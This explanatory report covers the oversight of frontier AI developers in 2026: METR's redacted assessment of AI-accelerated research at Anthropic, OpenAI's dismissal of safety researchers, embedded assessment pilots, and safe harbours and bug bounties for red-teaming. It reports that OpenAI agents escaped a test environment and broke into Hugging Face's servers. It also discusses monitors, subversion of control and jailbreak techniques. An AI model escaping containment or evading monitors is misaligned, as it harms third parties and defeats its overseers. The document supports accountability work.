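METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace has doubled and the causes add together, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation.

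Anthropic's employees did not agree on the cause either. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they could now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, which staff answered with emojis, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

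An employee can work 12 times faster without the company's models improving 12 times faster, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

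Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Since growth in computing power had not sped up, Cotra estimated that better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. She assumed that researchers' work and the computing power for experiments were equally important in finding them. In a simple model, the rate of discovery is then proportional to √(L × C), where L is researchers' work and C is computing power for experiments. If C stays the same, finding methods twice as fast takes four times as much work, and finding them three times as fast takes nine times as much.

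Cotra raised the result to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the match only weakly supports either number. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumed importance of computing power, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, as METR had warned in its review of Anthropic's earlier survey. Still, the calculation shows that the polls and METR's overall estimate can both be roughly right.

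METR found that AI was mostly helping people do research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though some researchers described early signs of such contributions.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information in the assessment that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but said that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them.

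Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, also called the details commercially sensitive. He acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

This is a reasonable explanation for at least some of the redactions, though a company concerned only with profit would want to hide the same details. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and readers cannot tell whether the company removed more than it needed to.

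METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that the table and notes elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This is much more informative than the Frontier Risk Report, where details could be left out without any indication to the reader.

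Readers can still examine the analysis of Anthropic's index, compare the alternative estimates and decide whether "about twice" is a fair summary of them. They can also test the released models themselves. But Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. The best public evidence of a lasting acceleration therefore includes scores for models that outsiders cannot test.

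Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the rest. Cotra noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. These findings are the most important ones for predicting how quickly AI will advance.

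Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Publishing that evidence might not remove the uncertainty.

METR disclosed other facts that help readers decide how far to trust it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

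METR also disclosed that Anthropic had ended part of the investigation before METR reached a conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic's decision doesn't show that the result would have been embarrassing, but because METR could disclose it, people can ask Anthropic about it.

### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

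On 15 October, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic gave them equipment and a place to work.

The French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Up to May, the company could have blocked METR's reviews of its reports entirely. The new terms also give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI, which requires written approval. But Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, and the November assessment showed that an evaluator who is free to publish its conclusions may still be unable to publish most of the evidence for them.

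Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defended keeping some information private because it could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company said that evaluators needed expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they were evaluating. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access. The November assessment does poorly on repeatability, because outsiders can't repeat an interview with an Anthropic researcher or rerun an analysis of hidden data. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

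Anthropic has a different financial arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it chose in September to evaluate its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture but said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

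Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Until such standards exist, each company can negotiate its own terms with each evaluator. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which puts it in a stronger financial position than an evaluator that depends on its clients, but it still can't investigate a company that refuses to let it in.

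### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published on 14 August, rated the risk of catastrophe as low in its section on automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company seemed less sure of this than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

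According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this on the day of publication and explained that the baseline was the speed of the work without AI.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate what one of the company's leading indicators implied about the pace of research, and got 1.97 times the old rate. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

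Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its estimate of 1.97, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But the same wording would have been true of an estimate of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. The measurements were far too uncertain for a 1.5% gap to show which side of 2 the true figure was on, and only the private version conveyed that doubt.

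In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which corrected the impression that the acceleration was clearly below two. METR could make this correction because it had seen the private version of the report. The public learned of the correction almost 12 weeks after Anthropic published the report.

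### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other resources.

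In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate supports that conclusion, but its lower estimates do not. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate, so a slow period before October 2025 would be the wrong baseline.

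On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The amendment came five days after METR published, but Anthropic had already said it was close to the threshold, so the timing does not show that METR's findings caused the change.

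The decision could affect how much outsiders can check, since crossing the threshold is one of the conditions that can trigger a mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. The company's stated reason for the decision is especially hard to check. METR saw forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic redacted the details.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the full assessment without making Anthropic's training methods public.

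## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and its terms for outside assessors

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been METR's technical contact for an investigation into OpenAI's agents. It dismissed two of his colleagues at about the same time. METR was then interviewing Anthropic's staff. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors", under rules about whom they could talk to and what they could publish.

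In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and, without anyone ordering it, broken into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

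Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to warnings. An outsider can hardly check these without working inside the company.

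### The dismissals

Tomek Korbak, METR's contact, and Mikita Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They also studied monitorability, or how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported concerns that OpenAI's latest Astra model was harder to monitor. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak later wrote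 that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied on X the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the three had done.

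### What is in dispute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers and cited their handling of information as the reason. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules, whether the rules were clear, and why the company fired them.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Korbak and colleagues add that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that he had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face when it spoke to Forlini.

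The two accounts of Korbak's case may describe the same conduct, because a message to METR could have been part of his job and still have contained something OpenAI had not cleared METR to see. Whether his dismissal was fair depends on what he shared and what the policy said at the time, neither of which is public.

Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She says messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. This should be the easiest of the disputes to settle, because email logs and IT requests would normally show when each event happened.

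Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

All three deny leaking to The Information, and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised the rumour with them. OpenAI has not given specific reasons for the dismissals, so outsiders don't know whether it suspected them of either.

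The researchers' account is much more detailed than OpenAI's, but they have an obvious interest in clearing their names, and they can't know everything the company's investigation found. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little. Describing a dismissal in detail may invade the privacy of the people involved, and here it might also require revealing the information the company was trying to protect.

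OpenAI could still publish the rules that applied in August on sharing information with outside evaluators, without saying who broke them or what anyone shared. If the rules were as "clear" as the company says, publishing them would support its claim and show its remaining staff what they are allowed to do.

### Why evaluators need to talk to staff

An evaluator who relies on documents can ask only about problems that somebody has written down. The people who answer an evaluator's official questions may also be wrong, as happened during METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

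Suppose a company gives an assessor every warning its monitoring system issued in March, and none is alarming. Over lunch, an engineer mentions that the system was off for nine days that month while the company moved it to new servers. The records are genuine, but nobody wrote a report about the gap, so without that conversation the assessor would have assumed that those days passed without problems.

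Suppose the engineer has just seen a colleague lose his job over how he talked to an evaluator, and doesn't know what the colleague said wrong. The engineer may decide not to mention the gap. If so, the assessor cannot tell whether the engineer is afraid to talk or has nothing to report.

Unclear rules can do more damage here than strict ones. If a company forbids staff to discuss training methods but allows them to discuss monitoring failures, the engineer knows the remark about the nine days is safe. If staff have to guess, cautious people will avoid both subjects. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They say former colleagues are already afraid, which is plausible, but there is no independent evidence of how many have stopped talking.

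OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling these conversations. METR also reviews the safety work of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A casual remark about a training method could be valuable to a rival, though nothing suggests that METR passed anything on. Details of how AI agents broke into another company's servers could also help criminals. A company that couldn't enforce its confidentiality rules would probably let in fewer evaluators.

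### The November agreements

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but on 16 November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which tests before release tend to miss.

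METR's main assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model saved during training, records of what the model did and the monitors' reports. OpenAI chose the training run and the limits on access, but METR sets its own priorities within them. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, following the exercise METR published in October.

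Apollo has the most ambitious task. Its staff of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or over later models, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
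- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Apollo's design lets readers check specific claims rather than rely on a general verdict that the models seemed safe. If Apollo can support the first two claims but not the third, readers will know that the remaining doubt concerns what models have done inside the company.

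Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a narrower task. For six weeks from early December, its staff will work on site and review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. They can read the models' full written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety cases, and they can run their own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

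Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. It specialises in interpretability, and its researchers will examine the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work may do more to improve OpenAI's models than to let the public check the company's claims about them.

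### Rules for staff, conflicts and disputes

OpenAI has approved some employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

That rule makes trade secrets less likely to leak, but it could discourage the engineer who knew about the nine days. An engineer who was not on the list could not explain the gap without OpenAI learning of the conversation. For serious concerns, OpenAI has an anonymous line for employees, prohibits retaliation against people who raise them, and recognises their right to go to government agencies. But none of these gets the information to Apollo, and an engineer may not think a monitoring gap is worth reporting.

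Outside evaluators and AI companies often hire from the same small group of people. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for the programme therefore cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it has assessed.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable checks on people who will see a company's secrets. But a company could also use them to keep out its toughest critics, and if it cited security, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

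If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it starts with its contact at the company and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and was one of the bodies the dismissed researchers addressed in their letter. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant further access.

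OpenAI's September principles for outside assessments also include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, and its November rules provide for "responsible disclosure periods". Such delays come from coordinated disclosure of software flaws, and they make sense if an assessor discovers a way for an agent to avoid a monitor. They are harder to justify if an assessor finds that training has rewarded a model for deception, because publishing that would not give attackers a ready-made method, and OpenAI might keep using the model during the delay.

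### Control over what assessors publish

The terms Apollo and Transluce have described are better than OpenAI's 2025 requirement of written approval and do not give OpenAI a veto over the findings as a whole. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable.

OpenAI can still keep a lot out of the reports. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, and Transluce's cover intellectual property and other non-public information. Embedded assessors are there to examine non-public information, so that category could include most of what they learn.

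Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. For those models, the restriction works much like a veto. Outsiders know least about such models, and the Hugging Face hack showed that an AI system can cause harm outside a company before the company sells it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over OpenAI and may be able to act on them, but the public will have to trust that it does.

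Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation that the information is correct. This protects OpenAI from a report based on gossip or an employee's mistake. OpenAI can also sometimes keep an accurate but embarrassing fact out of the report by declining to confirm it.

Both assessors have negotiated some protection against this through meta-transparency, the right to tell the public what limits they worked under even when they cannot publish the evidence. Apollo calls this right an essential part of its agreement. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It can also explain how redactions affect readers' ability to judge its work.

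If Apollo heard about the nine days without monitoring, it might look for a gap in the system's logs. If it found one, the logs could serve as independent evidence. If the logs were missing and OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could not report the gap. But it could report that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation, and that Apollo therefore could not conclude that models had behaved well throughout their internal use. Readers would not learn what had happened in March, but they would know not to treat Apollo's third claim as established. A journalist or a member of Congress could then ask OpenAI why it had refused.

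Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators' terms. These rights go further than METR's terms for its Frontier Risk Report, under which a company could drop out without readers knowing.

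One weakness of meta-transparency is that a redaction looks the same whether it hides a serious failure or an ordinary trade secret. Meta-transparency also puts pressure on a company only if people notice the disclosure and the company cares what they think. But it stops readers from mistaking a partial assessment for a complete one, and it is a small burden on OpenAI if the company has nothing important to hide.

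The first complaints about the limits came before any of the reports. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that restricted access might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The article attributes that warning to Apollo in one place and to researchers at Nightingale in another, so it is weak evidence of what Apollo thinks. Apollo's reports should settle the matter, because Apollo has the right to name the questions it could not answer.

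### Altman's promise

Altman made his promise in September, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan and while the Hugging Face hack was still causing alarm. "Employee-like access" has no fixed definition, but GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, describes it as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. GovAI also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's pilots provide part of this:

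| What GovAI describes or recommends | What the pilots provide |
|---|---|
| Internal systems | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Staff | For Apollo, approved employees, with others on request |
| Documentation | Selected records, including some safety cases |
| Continuous assessment | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack matters because engineers are likely to discuss a broken monitor there before anyone writes a formal report. OpenAI has some reason to withhold it, since it also contains private conversations and details of unrelated projects. But the company could let assessors search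 the channels where staff discuss monitoring.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had picked good partners, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's September commitment. He noticed that OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and had not mentioned that commitment. According to Anthropic, companies pledged under the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That standard is much easier to meet than Altman's, and OpenAI has plausibly met it.

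OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for judging its safety claims. Starting small is sensible when a company has never had outsiders work this closely with its staff, and OpenAI had no legal duty to run the pilots. But Altman had not promised a small start, and Anthropic had already given a METR team what it called employee-like access a month earlier.

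Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. The pilots' terms only partly address these concerns. The assessors can report publicly that OpenAI refused them access, but the published terms do not require the company to delay or change a model because of what they find.

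## Research without the company's permission

METR, Apollo and Transluce had to sign agreements before they could work inside AI companies. Anyone with an account can test a model that is already on sale, but the company can close the account, and its terms often forbid the tests most likely to reveal a danger. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Its 23 authors work on AI safety, security, privacy and law. According to Stanford HAI, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

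### How the rules deter testing

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model, and its terms of service make that policy legally binding. The rules are meant to stop criminals, but they also restrict researchers. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help write ransomware has to ask it to, which breaks the same rule as a criminal's request. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI and found that all five prohibit abuse of the platform, which often includes bypassing a model's safeguards.

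The most common penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, but kept most of the details private to protect the people involved. One public case involved the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of Longpre's paper, who investigated what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. A ban can also halt an academic's unrelated projects that use the same account.

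Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who tricks a chatbot. The paper cites no case of an AI developer suing an academic for testing a model. Its closest example is a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, in which OpenAI responded that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

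Fear of being sued can stop research even when no one sues. The paper cites a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they thought Elon Musk might sue them. The authors and their colleagues also described AI researchers who waited to see whether others got into trouble, chose milder subjects, or shared their findings only with close contacts. These accounts came from informal conversations, and the authors acknowledge that the accounts leave out anyone who had given up such research altogether.

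The deterrent was far from complete, though. Outsiders had already shown that translating requests into less widely used languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and that customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's own retraining service. The paper says OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But researchers cannot plan a long project around the hope that a company won't enforce its rules.

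### What the seven developers offered

The authors reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024:

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Offered appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
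| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress testing, but made no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |

"Security research" in these policies meant looking for conventional flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. The policies usually did not protect a researcher who got a model to produce hate speech or bomb instructions. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a finding could judge the person who published it. OpenAI added model safety research to its policy after reading a draft of the proposal, although the authors thought the new wording left some doubt about what it covered.

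### A promise not to sue

The proposal has two parts. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would promise not to sue anyone who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. The developer would treat the research as authorised and waive any terms that forbade it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith.

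In return, researchers would test only the permitted systems, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws. If the company and a researcher disagreed about whether the researcher had followed the rules, the researcher might have to justify the work in court, but the company would not have the final say.

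A company can give up only its own right to sue, and it cannot authorise a crime. In some places, it is illegal to generate certain images even to test whether a model will produce them. Some researchers therefore wanted governments to say when they would not prosecute such testing.

### A fair way to keep an account

A company that doesn't sue a researcher can still suspend their account. The technical safe harbour would require a developer to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and to restore accounts suspended by mistake. This is harder to design than protection from lawsuits, because a company's monitoring system may detect the same messages from a researcher and a criminal.

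Under one of the paper's two proposed solutions, universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and give them access through the organisation's own keys, the codes that identify a customer to the model. Each organisation would answer for any misuse of its keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

Under the other arrangement, researchers would register their projects in advance, giving their names, institution, account key, dates and the forbidden subjects they planned to test. Suppose two accounts each ask a model 300 questions about ransomware on the same night, and only one is registered, to a university laboratory studying malicious software from June to August. The company can suspend the unregistered account at once. It can check the registered account's activity against the form and call the laboratory if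 something still looks wrong. If the registered account starts asking how to grow anthrax, which is outside its stated subject, the company has good reason to suspend it. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days.

Registration disadvantages people outside institutions. One suggested test is whether the account belongs to a recognised research organisation, which might have excluded Southen, whose case the paper uses to show why protection is needed.

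### The companies' strongest objection

A safe harbour could help people who only pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that it would protect only those who followed the rules, so malicious users would gain nothing. This argument works for lawsuits, which are filed after the conduct in question, but less well for the most dangerous information, because a company that later discovers a registered user lied cannot take back instructions the model has already given.

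Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2026, when it banned accounts that had used Claude for research on dangerous diseases. In all five cases it described, Anthropic suspected that the people involved had ties to a government or military in a banned country, had hidden their identity and location, or both, according to Common Dreams. But it did not know whether they were trying to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Registration would make it easier to spot people who hide their identity, but a state laboratory with a respectable name could still register.

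The scale of enforcement is another difficulty. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. The company now has the appeals process that the 2024 review could not find, but the figures don't show how many of those users were researchers or how long they waited. No company could investigate millions of bans by hand. This is an argument for registration, which would identify the few accounts that need a closer look.

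Longpre and colleagues accept that companies must also protect trade secrets and private data, and that the risks of their proposal need more study. Those risks vary widely by subject. A company has a strong case for vetting people who want to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker one for vetting an artist who wants to check whether an image generator copies films.

### Invited testers and bug bounties

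Some companies already invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI selects a network of red-teamers by application and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Other researcher programmes provide free credits or deeper access. But Longpre and colleagues report that some applicants never heard back, and that contacts at a company seemed to help.

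In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI have both since introduced such a process, known as a bug bounty.

Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays participants it has chosen up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions. To qualify, the jailbreak has to reveal detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a version of the model that they are authorised to attack, which gives them some of what a technical safe harbour would provide. They also sign a confidentiality agreement. Without permission, they may not disclose the jailbreaks they find, even after Anthropic has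 fixed them, or describe the safeguards they tested. Anyone can report a universal jailbreak of this kind through Anthropic's public form, but the company does not promise to pay for it.

Secrecy makes sense while a method still works, but it is harder to justify once the flaw is fixed. A participant may make Claude safer but cannot tell the public that the safeguards failed six times in a month, so the programme does not provide independent scrutiny.

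OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page. To qualify, the attack must hijack a user's agent at least half the time, though the programme also covers some other harmful actions by agents (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers can apply to join. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. A researcher who wants to measure how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice would struggle to fit the project into this programme.

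### The policies of 264 companies

These programmes belong to two of the largest developers. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies identified from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They found that 64% had some public way to report a flaw. About 40% offered rewards, 16% had a reporting policy without rewards, and most of the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI.

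The researchers sorted the companies into three groups:

- Proactive companies (46) said which AI flaws they wanted to hear about, or at least gave people somewhere to send them. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic gave some of the fullest guidance.
- Silent companies (115) accepted reports but had not written anything about AI in their own policies.
- Restrictive companies (103) had no reporting channel or refused reports about AI.

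The third label is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw and only seven had decided to exclude AI. Companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had such a policy but had fixed at least one prompt injection.

Where policies did mention AI flaws, they treated some kinds much more favourably than others:

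| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying or stealing the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
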